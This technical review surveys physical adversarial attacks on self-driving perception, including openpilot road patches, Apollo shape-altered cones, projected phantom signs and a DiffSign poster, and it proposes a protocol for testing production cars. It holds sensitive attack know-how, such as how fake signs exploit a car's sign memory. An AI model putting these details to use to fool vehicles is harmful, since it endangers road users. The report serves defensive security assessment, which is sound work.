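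The researchers should also run a white-box attack on each target, because a replacement backbone may be more fragile. Testing a random pattern of the same strength would show how much damage any change to the image causes. They should train several copies of every target from different random starts, since a single pair of networks could be similar by chance. They should also repeat the experiment with a printed patch, because a result for faint digital patterns may not apply to printed patches.

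The researchers would also need about 680 independent scenes for each condition to have an 80% chance (the usual statistical standard) of distinguishing a collision rate of 10% from one of 15%. Testing every model on the same scenes could reduce that number, but 79 scenes would probably still be too few.

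## Tracing a flaw through open driving software

Open driving software offers a rough substitute for the missing controlled experiment on shared parts. Anyone can download several generations of the same stack and test which attacks on one generation still work on the next.

### What published weights give an attacker

An attacker who targets an open driving system can download its weights, calculate gradients from them, and test the attack on a desktop computer before trying it on a road. With a closed car, the attacker has to guess how closely a surrogate model resembles the real one. Every copy that runs the open weights has the same weakness, and the developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

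In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured how much gradients help. They reshaped a traffic cone so that the camera and lidar networks in Apollo 5.5 would both miss it. With gradients, the attack succeeded in all 100 test scenes. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations and needs no gradients, succeeded in only 9, although it tried twice as many shapes. Random dents of about the same size succeeded in 8.

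Keeping the weights secret makes an attack harder but not impossible. An attacker can buy or rent a car and reverse engineer its closed software, as researchers from the Chinese company Tencent did with Tesla's Autopilot. Open release also helps defenders, who can look for the same weaknesses without anyone's permission.

A company that builds a closed product from open driving code may keep the original network, retrain it, or replace it and keep only the code around it. The product inherits the flaws in whatever the company kept, but an outsider may be unable to find out what that was.

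### How a flaw gets from one system to another

A fork is a copy of a whole project that other people develop separately. It starts with every flaw in the original. A fork may have its own version numbers, and its developers may update the screens and car support while keeping an old driving network. The assessor should therefore find the last release the two projects share, then compare their weight files.

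Developers can also copy a single module, as Autoware did with Apollo's lidar network. The copied network keeps its weaknesses but may lose the filters and thresholds that surrounded it in Apollo.

A flaw in a common library such as ROS 2 could affect vehicles that share no perception network. ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, carries messages between the programs in a robot or vehicle, and Autoware runs on it. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists insecure integration of such third-party components among the new risks for vehicles that depend heavily on software.

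| Route | What the copy usually inherits | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fork of a whole stack | Weights, preprocessing and control code from the time of the split | Last common release, weight files, updates merged since |
| Module copied into another stack | One network or program | Weights after any format conversion, new input filters and thresholds, retraining |
| Common library, such as ROS 2 | Flaws in communication or data handling, but not in the driving network | Installed version, security settings, whether the vehicle uses the affected function |
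| Laboratory vehicle | The stack's default weights and settings, sometimes from an old release | Installed release, camera position and calibration, retraining on local roads or tracks |
| Closed product based on open code | Whatever the maker kept | The supplier's records, or the files on the vehicle |

Even if two systems use the same weights and preprocessing, the network may receive a different image in each because the systems differ in calibration, the numbers that describe a camera's lens, position and angle.

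### The road patch that steered openpilot

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked openpilot's lane centering, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. In the versions they tested, a network predicted the two lane lines and a driving path. The software averaged these into a desired path, giving more weight to the more confident predictions, and a controller steered the car along it. The attack used a large patch on the road that looked like a dirty repair. Grey marks on the patch made the network predict lane lines that bent to one side.

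At 72 km/h, a single misread frame can move the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres before the next frame, because openpilot limits steering changes. The patch so has to work on many frames in a row, and each small swerve changes what the camera sees next. The researchers therefore simulated the car's movement while designing the patch, so that each later frame showed the road from where the car would be by then.

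They inserted the patches digitally into 40 ten-second recordings, half from motorways and half from local roads, and tried to steer the car both left and right in each. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time. The success rate was 97.5% to 100%, depending on how faint the marks were, and the successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average.

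The team also tested transfer between the networks in openpilot 0.5.9, 0.6.6 and 0.7.0, which differ considerably. The smallest has 1.6 million weights and the largest 4.2 million, and the oldest uses a simpler method to carry information from one frame to the next. Patches succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on the version they were designed for, and an average of 63% of the time on the other two.

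Transferred patches thus kept about 65% of the white-box success rate. This figure is the same whether transfer success is divided by white-box success on the source version or on the target version, because each version served equally often as source and target. The paper gives no figures for individual pairs of versions, so the two most similar versions may account for much of the transfer. Moving to another version reduced the danger from an old patch but did not eliminate it. An attacker could also design a new patch for the new version, since every version was highly vulnerable to patches designed for it.

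Small differences in preprocessing or camera position are unlikely to protect a fork from this attack. The researchers tried five input filters, including JPEG compression and blurring. At settings that left normal lane keeping intact in every scenario, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The patches also worked at least 88% of the time from each of 27 starting positions, some close to the edge of the lane.

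The evidence from real hardware is more limited. The researchers printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with openpilot's own camera device. The software's steering command was 24.5° to the left with the patch, close to the planned 23.4°, and 0.9° to the right without it.

The researchers then drove a 2019 Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h and replaced the lane network's outputs with outputs recorded during a simulated attack, rather than laying a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. This shows that wrong lane predictions can make a car leave its lane, but not that a full-size patch would cause such predictions.

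In the Camry test, openpilot's lane departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same lane detector as the steering. Toyota's collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the researchers never saw the car's automatic braking activate.

### The object that camera and lidar both missed

Apollo combines camera and lidar partly so that one sensor can catch what the other misses. A sticker changes an object's colour but barely affects lidar, which measures shape. Cao and colleagues changed the object's shape, which alters both the lidar points and the camera image. They counted an attack as successful only when both networks missed the object, so that no rule for combining the two outputs could recover it.

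Apollo's preprocessing made the attack harder to design. The software divides the scene into cells and gives the lidar network summary values, such as the number of points in each cell. If a point moves slightly within its cell, the count stays the same, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The researchers got round this by replacing the hard cell boundaries with smooth ones in their calculations. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat a preprocessing step as a defence just because it blocks gradients.

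The team digitally placed altered cones, benches and toy cars seven metres ahead of the vehicle in recorded road scenes. The cones and benches went undetected in every scene, and the toy cars in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the networks.

The study took its networks from Apollo and from Autoware.AI, an earlier generation of Autoware. Because Autoware.AI included Apollo's lidar network, the researchers used lidar networks from two versions of Apollo, 2.5 and 5.5. They paired each with either Apollo 5.5's camera network or Autoware.AI's YOLOv3 detector. Toy cars designed to attack one of these four combinations also succeeded against the others about 75% of the time.

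That average probably overstates transfer between systems with no network in common. Each combination shares its lidar network with one of the other three and its camera network with another, so in eight of the twelve possible pairings the attack had to transfer to only one new network. The paper does not break the average down, but if those eight pairings averaged 85%, for example, the four with no common network would average only 55%.

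A test with printed cones at reduced scale has the same limitation. A cone designed to attack Apollo 5.5's two networks went undetected at 18 of 20 positions. When the researchers replaced the lidar network with the older one and kept the camera network, the cone went undetected at 17 positions, but the software also missed an ordinary cone at four. Counting only positions where the software detected the ordinary cone, the attack succeeded at 18 of 19 with the original networks and 14 of 16 with the older lidar network.

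The full-size test used only lidar. The researchers drove around a 75-centimetre box and a printed cube of the same size but with an altered shape. Apollo 2.5's lidar network detected the ordinary box in 84 of 99 frames and the altered cube in 1 of 108.

To test the effect on a whole system, the team ran Apollo in a driving simulator. The simulated car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. This is strong evidence that the attack works against that version of the full Apollo system in simulation, but the team did not repeat the test with the complete Autoware system.

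### What retraining does to an old attack

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied openpilot's Supercombo driving network and a YOLOv8 detector. They altered recorded images, then measured how much Supercombo misjudged the distance to the car ahead and how well YOLOv8 found stop signs.

An attack method's effect on openpilot was a poor guide to its effect on YOLOv8, because the most damaging method for one network was the least damaging for the other. Auto-PGD, an attack that takes many gradient steps, made cars within 20 metres appear 34.45 metres farther away to openpilot on average, but YOLOv8 still scored 95.1% for detection accuracy. Random noise shifted openpilot's distance estimate by only 0.30 metres but reduced YOLOv8's score to 70.5%.

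To test "transferability", the researchers retrained each network on images altered by one attack method and tested it on images altered by the others. They didn't test whether a pattern designed for openpilot works on YOLOv8 or the reverse. The results are still useful for assessing a retrained copy, because the test images appear to have been designed on the original network.

On that reading, the old Auto-PGD images became much less effective. After Supercombo was retrained on images from other attack methods or a mixture of methods, its average error for cars within 20 metres was between 5.84 and 16.83 metres, or 17% to 49% of the original error. The experiment doesn't show how the retrained networks would perform on images designed specifically to attack them.

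Retraining can also make a network worse. YOLOv8 scored 72.7% on images altered by a one-step gradient attack, but only 40.8% after retraining on images with sticker-like patterns. The openpilot network handled nearby cars much better after retraining on a mixture of attacks. But when the image contained random noise, it estimated that cars 60 to 80 metres away were about 43 metres closer than they were. A car that acted on such an estimate might brake unnecessarily.

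A retrained copy therefore needs its own tests, both with the old attack and in normal driving. An owner can't tell from the study whether a particular openpilot release is vulnerable, because it does not give the version of Supercombo and did not involve driving a car.

### Small laboratory vehicles

Universities often test attacks on small robots that cost far less than a car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) used two, the Waveshare JetRacer and the Yahboom ROSMaster X3. Both steered with a ResNet-18 network that the researchers started from public weights and trained on images of their own track. A laboratory that buys the same kit and starts from the same weights may have a closely related network.

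The team ran each attack ten times. Each run lasted 13 seconds, with five seconds of normal driving and eight under attack. The main results come from the X3 alone. On the robot's steering scale, the average deviation was 0.018 in normal driving, 0.272 under a one-step gradient attack and 0.419 under a ten-step attack. Lane lines projected onto the track caused a deviation of 0.274.

Of these attacks, only the projected lines could be carried out from outside the vehicle. For the others, the researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken into the robot's software. They also calculated the gradient attacks on the robot's own computer while the robot was driving. The ten-step attack increased processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, a slowdown that a printed pattern would not cause. Some of the extra deviation may therefore come from slow reactions rather than from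 the altered images.

The JetRacer was also 18% more susceptible than the other robot to altered steering commands, a difference the researchers attribute to the JetRacer's simpler controls. They did not design a pattern on one robot and try it on the other, so the study doesn't measure transfer. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to larger vehicles with several kinds of sensor. The results give other users of these robots a reason to run the same tests, but they provide very little evidence about road cars.

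### How an ordinary software flaw differs

Driving software can also have flaws that don't involve a neural network. The programs in Apollo exchange messages. For example, a lidar driver publishes its measurements, and the perception program receives them. A message can have dozens of fields, but permissions typically cover the whole message, so a program may be able to read fields it never uses or alter fields it only needs to pass on.

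In *AVGuardian*, Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues built a tool to find these excess permissions, ran it on the roughly 400,000 lines of code in Apollo 5.0, and found 581. In 520 cases, a program received a field it didn't use, which was true of 69% of the received fields the team examined. In the other 61, a program could change a field it only copied, which was true of 30% of the published fields they examined.

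Most of these permissions are harmless by themselves, but the team identified nine with important consequences for security or privacy. In simulation, a compromised sensor driver could make obstacles disappear from Apollo's perception or seem to be in another lane, and the car crashed. The attacker must first take control of a program inside the vehicle, which a road patch attack doesn't require.

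The researchers found the same pattern in Autoware but did not trace it to copied code. Both projects had defined large, general-purpose messages and let programs use them whole. Apollo's developers said they had probably done so to make outside contributions easier. Comparing files would not have revealed this shared weakness, because it came from the way both projects designed their messages.

Hong and colleagues built their fix into ROS, so the driving programs that run on it did not have to change. The fix removes fields that the recipient doesn't need and adds digital signatures to fields that a program may copy but not alter. It added 8 milliseconds to a 110-millisecond control cycle. Other stacks that use ROS could adopt the same approach, but a vehicle with a different messaging system would need its own version. Baidu's developers confirmed that the attacks were valid under the researchers'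 assumptions, but the paper reports no resulting change to Apollo.

An engineer can check a fix like this by trying to alter a protected field and confirming that the software rejects the change. Once a vehicle has the fix, the attacker can no longer misuse that permission. A compromised program could still falsify data it is supposed to produce, and forks that never adopt the update would keep the flaw.

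A weakness in a network arises from many weights acting together, so developers can't fix it by correcting a line of code. They can retrain or replace the network, but the new one may fail on a different pattern. Assessing the new network therefore requires trying to design a new attack as well as replaying the old one.

### Whether open stacks can stand in for commercial cars

A result on openpilot applies directly to cars that run the same release. It is harder to tell whether the result applies at all to a Tesla or another car with closed software.

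The best argument for using open stacks as stand-ins is that they can disprove a general safety claim. Many engineers assumed that an attacker could not fool camera and lidar at once, and Cao and colleagues produced a counterexample. A carmaker that relies on the same assumption now needs evidence from its own system, even if it has never used Apollo's code.

Open driving software also lets researchers see why an attack works. In the Camry test, they traced the failure of the lane departure warning to the detector it shared with the steering. An assessor can ask any carmaker whether its warning and steering also share a detector. Sato and colleagues argue that other lane-centering systems with similar neural networks are vulnerable because of their design. That is plausible if it means that some harmful pattern probably exists for each system. But the patch designed to attack openpilot might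 not work on the others, and the researchers say they could not test whether it would.

Patches lost about a third of their success even between versions of openpilot from the same developer. Networks from different companies may have less in common, so patches may transfer less well between them, but none of these studies measures transfer from open driving software to a commercial car.

Commercial systems can also have features that open stacks lack, such as the lasting memory for signs that Wang and colleagues found. A hiding attack could therefore work less well on a commercial car than in a test on an open stack with an ordinary tracker.

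Age is a further problem, because the open stacks themselves have changed since the studies.

| Study | Version tested | Relevant difference in later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | openpilot 0.5.9, 0.6.6 and 0.7.0 | In openpilot 0.11, predicted lane lines feed the display rather than the driving policy |
| Cao and colleagues | Apollo 2.5 and 5.5, with YOLOv3 from Autoware.AI | Apollo 9.0 has a new default camera detector. Autoware 2.0.0 uses CenterPoint for lidar by default but still offers Apollo's network |
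| Hong and colleagues | Apollo 5.0 and an early Autoware release | An assessor would need to examine the current messages and permissions |
| Chen and colleagues | An unspecified version of Supercombo | Unknown, because the starting version is unknown |

The change in openpilot matters most for the road patch, which was designed to bend the predicted lane lines. On version 0.11, the patch might bend only the lines on the screen, or it might still affect the steering, since the driving policy uses the same camera. The more recent light test on a comma 3X did not measure steering, so it doesn't resolve this.

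An assessor could make the opposite mistake with Apollo's lidar network. If they dismissed the 2021 study as out of date, they could overlook an Autoware vehicle that uses the "apollo" option and still runs a network closely related to the one that failed to detect the altered cube.

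## Testing whether an attack reaches production vehicles

To find out whether an attack works on a car with closed software, someone has to test it on that car, because results from open driving software can't settle the question. Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks on four recent car models, more than any earlier study of this kind had covered. The attacks mostly failed, but two of them worked every time on one of the cars.

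### Thirty combinations on four cars

All three attacks hide a real sign by adding printed patches to it. RP2 comes from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* and SIB from *Seeing isn't Believing*. Jia and colleagues published the third, FTE, in 2022. Wang's group chose the three attacks because they were the only sign-hiding patches known to have transferred between models in physical tests.

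None of the three attacks had public code, so the group rebuilt them from the papers, consulted the original designers, and tested the rebuilt versions on the original source models. RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% in the original paper. SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5%, and FTE 98.7%, compared with 98.8%. Poor rebuilding is therefore unlikely to explain the attacks' failures on the cars.

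The researchers designed each of three attacks on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car recognises only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both, which makes five functions to attack. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of function, attack and surrogate three times.

The cars were tested on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They drove towards the signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign is before the car reaches it. The cars display a new speed limit only when they are about halfway past the sign, so the researchers checked the display at that point. With clean signs, every car displayed the right sign in all three runs.

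| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that succeeded on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10, designed on Faster R-CNN |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10, designed on YOLOv5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30, or 6.67% |

Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the car that recognises stop signs and speed limit signs, and they worked in all three runs. No attack worked on that car's speed limit function. The published transfer rates did not predict which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, and Jia and colleagues had reported that it succeeded on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four of these cars.

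The 6.67% is the share of combinations that worked, not the share of cars at risk. An attacker can try several patches and keep the one that works, so a function is vulnerable if any patch works on it. By that count, one of the two stop-sign functions and none of the three speed limit functions were vulnerable.

Three runs are also too few to show that a patch never works. A patch that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 5% of tests. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs probably wouldn't change the results, because every combination either always worked or always failed. That may be right for drives on one afternoon in the same light, but it doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. They had a stronger, practical reason to stop at three runs. Three runs with all the signs took more than two hours per car, and the light would have changed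 during a much longer session.

Nobody outside the carmaker can say why one car's stop-sign function was so vulnerable. The researchers suggest that the company may have tuned it to avoid false alarms. Requiring more confidence before the system reports a sign makes signs easier to hide. Another possibility is that long development cycles left the car with an older network.

### How a car's memory changes the odds

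Wang and colleagues attribute part of the low success rate to spatial memorization, the lasting memory for signs that many commercial cars have. To find it, they parked a car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the empty spot.

Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every run. As they passed the place where the sign had been, a new speed limit appeared on the display or a stop sign disappeared from it, so these cars must have stored the sign's position as well as its type. The fourth car, which recognises only stop signs, no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds in any run.

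To estimate how memory affects an attack, the researchers divide the approach into *n* stretches of road and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ. The car can detect a clean sign from distance *d*, drives at speed *v*, and needs a time *t* to store a sign. It therefore has about *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances to store one. The estimated system-level success rates are

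hiding: *f*₁^(*m*/*n*) × *f*₂^(*m*/*n*) × … × *f*ₙ^(*m*/*n*)

appearing: 1 − (1 − *f*₁)^(*m*/*n*) × (1 − *f*₂)^(*m*/*n*) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*)

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an attack that never works during one half of the approach and always works during the other, so it succeeds in 50% of frames. A hiding attack with this pattern always fails, because the car stores the sign during the half when the attack doesn't work, whereas an appearing attack always succeeds.

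In the earlier calculation, a patch that hid the sign 90% of the time at each of ten independent chances succeeded overall about 35% of the time. A fake sign that is detected only 10% of the time at each chance can be more dangerous, because it needs to be detected only once and so succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

These figures change if the light differs from one drive to the next, because the results within a drive then tend to match. Suppose half the drives take place in good light, where the patch hides the sign 99% of the time at each chance, and half in poor light, where it does so 81% of the time. The average is still 90%, but hiding now succeeds on about 51% of drives instead of 35%. An appearing attack that works 1% of the time at each chance in one light and 19% in the other would succeed on about 49% of drives instead of 65%. If all ten chances on a drive always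 turned out the same way, hiding would succeed on 90% of drives and appearing on 10%.

Memory also changes how speed affects an attack. If a car can detect a sign from 40 metres and needs one second to store it, it has about 18 chances to do so at 5 mph but only three at 30 mph. A patch that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance would succeed on 15% of the slow drives and 73% of the fast ones. The rooftop test may therefore have understated how well the hiding attacks would work at ordinary speeds. An ordinary tracker can have the opposite effect, as in the simulation by Shen and colleagues, where hiding worked only at the lowest speed.

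The same formula helps explain the high rates in the original papers, which mostly counted frames. When Wang's group tested the three hiding attacks on six public detectors, the attacks worked in 39.1% of frames on average, but the estimated system-level rate was only 12.6%. That estimate averages over three road speeds and a range of guesses about how quickly a car stores a sign. Chance could account for the difference between it and the 6.67% from the cars.

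SIB, which has a hiding and an appearing version, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. On the model it was designed for, the hiding version worked in about three times as many frames as the appearing version. When the measure included memory, the appearing version did better, at 87.6% against 45.1%. On the six other detectors, the estimates were 64.2% for the appearing version and 12.4% for the hiding version.

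But memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on the cars. The car without a lasting memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the stop-sign function that was fooled belonged to a car with a lasting memory. At 5 mph, that car took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, and the two successful patches must have kept it from storing the sign throughout that time.

An attack can also make a car read one sign as another. Its effect then depends on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with later ones, which outsiders rarely know. A misreading from far away is enough if the car keeps the first reading, but otherwise the attack must still work when the car is close to the sign. This matters for infrared attacks like the one by Kühr and colleagues, in which some models misread a speed limit sign from a distance but often read it correctly close up.

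### What the 33.2% estimate covers

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the vehicles with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. They say they tested four of five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but don't say which four because they had agreed with the manufacturers to keep the tested cars anonymous. For the estimate, they divided the 2023 sales of all five brands, about 4.4 million vehicles, by 13.3 million, the most vehicles with sign recognition that could have been sold that year.

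The total includes a brand that the group didn't test. Without it, the share would fall to about 19% if that brand is Toyota, or 30% if it is Mazda. The calculation also assumes that all of a brand's models have the same sign recognition as the one tested, but a brand can use different suppliers, cameras and software releases in different models.

The bigger problem is that the estimate counts brands instead of parts. If the vulnerable car uses a supplier's module, cars from brands outside the list may have the same weakness. Most of the brand's other cars may not have the weakness if the carmaker tuned the software for that one model. Two of the four cars could also contain the same module, so the study may cover fewer than four separate systems. The paper doesn't identify the suppliers, so the 33.2% is best treated as a rough market share for the brands involved. To estimate how far a flaw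 reaches, an assessor would need to count the vehicles with the same module generation and software release.

### An altered speed sign and Mobileye's camera

Older tests on named supplier modules are easier to use for that purpose. In February 2020, the security company McAfee published tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose cameras used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip.

The team first designed stickers using its own sign classifier, connected to a webcam. In the laboratory, one set made the classifier read a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. When the researchers tested the Teslas with stickers on signs, the Mobileye camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. A sticker may therefore cause a second system to make a mistake, but not the one its designer wanted.

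The researchers then removed stickers one at a time to see when the attack would stop working. A single strip of black tape was enough to produce the same 85 mph reading. That version needed no surrogate model, so it is better evidence of a flaw in how this camera read digits than of transfer between networks.

The misreading could also make the car speed up, because drivers of some Teslas could set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read. In the test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. McAfee reported that the testers braked well before the car reached that speed, and that the effect seemed possible only when the driver first switched on cruise control in a certain way. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* instead reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph.

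Any car with the same Mobileye hardware and software might misread the sign, but it would speed up only if its maker had also connected sign readings to the cruise control. McAfee tested the EyeQ3 only in Teslas, so its results don't show what another carmaker's EyeQ3 system would have displayed or done.

A Mobileye spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign could fool a person too, and that the company didn't regard this as an attack. Mobileye also told Fortune (2020) that it had designed the system to assist a human driver. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign didn't notice the alteration, but that doesn't show whether they read it as 35 or 85. Researchers could test Mobileye's argument by showing the sign to drivers at normal distances and asking them what it says.

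Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it wouldn't fix the problem in that generation of hardware, which owners couldn't upgrade. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions of its camera handled such cases. The attack failed when McAfee tried it on a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, although McAfee describes that testing as very limited. A flaw in EyeQ3 therefore gives an assessor reason to test later Mobileye products, but it isn't evidence that they have the flaw.

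### Projected signs and pedestrians

Also in 2020, *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, tested phantoms, their term for projected or on-screen pictures of signs, people or cars. The attacker needs neither a surrogate model nor knowledge of the target's network, because the picture looks like the real object. The researchers tested phantoms on a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware and on the Mobileye 630 PRO, which warns the driver but doesn't control the car.

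Ars Technica's *Signs from above* describes the Mobileye test, in which a drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building beside a Renault Captur. The speed limit that the device displayed to the driver rose from 30 to 90 km/h. The device ignored signs of the wrong shape but accepted signs of the wrong colour or size. The Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 mph for a pedestrian projected onto the road, even though it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could have shown that nobody was there.

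A phantom needs to appear only briefly. One shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and one shown for an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye device, according to Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reprinted Wired article. The researchers' project page also gives an eighth of a second for a test in which a Tesla stopped at a fake sign in a billboard advertisement. But *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) gives half a second for the stop sign in that test, so the eighth-of-a-second figure should not be relied on for Tesla.

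The researchers attribute the weakness to how object detectors are trained. The detectors learn from pictures of real objects, and nothing in their training teaches them to reject a projection. If that is right, systems from different companies can have the same weakness even if they share no parts, and an inventory of parts wouldn't reveal it.

Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* reports that Tesla declined to comment on the early findings because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign function. The objection is fair for the early stop-sign result, since customers' cars didn't behave that way, and the researchers left that demonstration out of their paper at the time. The researchers replied that the change hadn't affected the car's braking for phantom pedestrians or its steering along projected lane lines. Later in 2020, Tesla told them that Autopilot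 was meant for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel.

Threatpost also quotes the researchers as saying Mobileye had told them there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw". Ars Technica uses almost the same words in its reporter's summary of a call with Mobileye executives, so the wording may not be the company's own. According to Ars Technica, Mobileye considered it acceptable for the device to react to any image of a sign, and thought this level of recognition would be good enough for partly self-driving cars, which could check the camera against other information such as GPS.

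Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, argued that phantoms wouldn't fool cars with lidar, because lidar measures distance and a picture has no depth. Nassi's group hadn't tested such cars. Nassi replied that a car will probably have accidents if it ignores everything that only one sensor detects. Lidar also helps less against a fake sign on a real billboard than against a phantom pedestrian, because the billboard has a solid surface for the laser to hit.

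A later study, *bAdvertisement* (2022), found that the Mobileye 630 PRO was still vulnerable. The device accepted road signs printed inside advertisements and ignored a sign's colour and surroundings. A printed advertisement can stay beside the road all day, so the attack no longer needs a projector or a hacked screen.

### A fake sign disguised as street art

The phantoms looked like real signs to people too. DiffSign, the attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, is meant to produce pictures that only a car would take for a sign. Its designers used an image generator, a network that draws pictures from written descriptions. They adjusted each picture until YOLOv5 detected the chosen sign in it, while steering the generator away from readable clues such as the word "STOP".

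In outdoor tests on six other detectors, a printed DiffSign poster of a fake stop sign fooled YOLOv4 in 64% of frames and the other five in 81% to 100%. When both attacks were pasted into photos, SIB's appearing attack did much worse than DiffSign. It succeeded 98.6% of the time on its source model but at most 20.4% on any of the other seven detectors.

According to the paper, the reasons for DiffSign's strong transfer are still poorly understood, but one experiment suggests a possible explanation. When the researchers removed the text from generated stop signs, people recognised only 19% of them, while the detector recognised 82%. Removing the octagonal shape reduced the detector's rate to 62%. If other detectors also rely more on shape and colour than on text, a picture that keeps those features could fool many of them.

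On two commercial cars from leading brands, DiffSign succeeded in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. One car displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit and the other a false "Children Crossing" sign. The researchers placed the attack posters both in front of the cars and to the side. After each run, they moved the car away to clear its memory.

The 97% and 6.67% figures can't be compared directly because DiffSign differs from the three earlier attacks in too many ways. DiffSign makes signs appear, which a car's memory makes easier, while the others had to hide signs. DiffSign is also newer, and its designers tested different signs on two unnamed cars. Still, its results show that the earlier attacks' failures shouldn't reassure a carmaker about attacks that make signs appear.

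The 97% is the rate of wrong displays. DiffSign made a simulated car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs, but the paper doesn't report that the commercial cars braked. The paper also doesn't show that DiffSign works on those cars at night. In the outdoor tests, the fake stop sign worked in only 47.8% of night-time frames on the source model. The researchers expect a car's memory to raise that to 100% at the system level, but they tested the commercial cars only on a sunny afternoon.

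The disguise was also imperfect. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign image contained a real sign of the kind it imitated, and 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

### A protocol for testing production vehicles

The assessor should first print the attack and check that it still works on the model it was designed for, as Wang's group did. If it doesn't, its failure on a car isn't evidence that the car resists it. The assessor should also record the car's module generation, software release and settings, and use only functions available to customers, to avoid a dispute like Tesla's with Nassi and colleagues.

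The assessor should next do clean runs, without the attack. For a hiding attack, the car must reliably display the unaltered sign, because otherwise a missing sign may not be due to the attack. The assessor should also try a patch of the same size with a meaningless pattern, because any patch covers part of the sign. For an appearing attack, the assessor should compare the results with those for an ordinary logo or piece of street art of the same size in the same place. The assessor should alternate clean and attack runs, so that a change in the light affects both, and measure the light each time.

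The car's memory has to be empty between runs. If it still holds a sign from an earlier run, one success by an appearing attack could be counted several times. Testers can confirm that the memory is empty by driving away, then passing the spot with no sign there and checking that the display stays blank.

The number of runs depends on how low a success rate the assessor needs to rule out. The table applies to independent runs in which the attack never works.

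| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Thirty drives on one afternoon give weaker evidence than the table suggests, because they share the same light and the same printed copy of the attack. Spreading the drives over several days and using more than one printed copy would make the test better. A rate of 5% may still be too high for a sign that thousands of cars pass every day.

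To find out whether a shared module is responsible, the assessor needs to test several vehicles that contain it. None of the tests above compared cars from different makers known to have the same module and software release. The following vehicles are the most useful to test alongside the first car.

| Additional vehicle | If the attack also works | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Another brand with the same module and software release | The flaw is probably in the module | The lens, the mounting position or the carmaker's own settings or code may matter |
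| The same model with a newer software release | The update probably didn't fix the flaw | The update may have fixed it, so cars without the update need attention |
| A car with a different supplier's module | The weakness extends beyond one supplier | The attack may be specific to the first module, or may need a new design for the second |

On each run, testers should record what the car displayed separately from what it did, because different companies' products may be responsible for each. In McAfee's test, one company's camera made the mistake and another company's product accelerated the car. A video of the display is better evidence than an observer's notes, especially if the reviewer doesn't know which sign the car was passing. Nguyen and colleagues argue for testing on real hardware with the full control loop running.

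The temporary rooftop sign in the test by Wang and colleagues wasn't on any map, so map data can't have caused the failures. On a public road, though, a car's map might include a stop sign that a patch has hidden from its camera, so the two successful patches could be less effective there. An assessor who knows that a car uses map data should repeat the test at a closed site where the map already contains the sign.

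These tests should take place where nobody else can encounter the attack. Wang's group made sure the road was empty of other people and vehicles and that nobody could see the altered signs from a public road. Nassi and colleagues got permission to use a campus road and put a television screen there instead of hacking a real billboard. A parking roof limits the car to walking pace or a little more, and speed can make an attack more or less effective. Tests at normal speeds require a closed track with long clear areas, a driver ready to brake or steer, and an agreed speed at which to end the run. The team should count and remove every altered sign before the track reopens.

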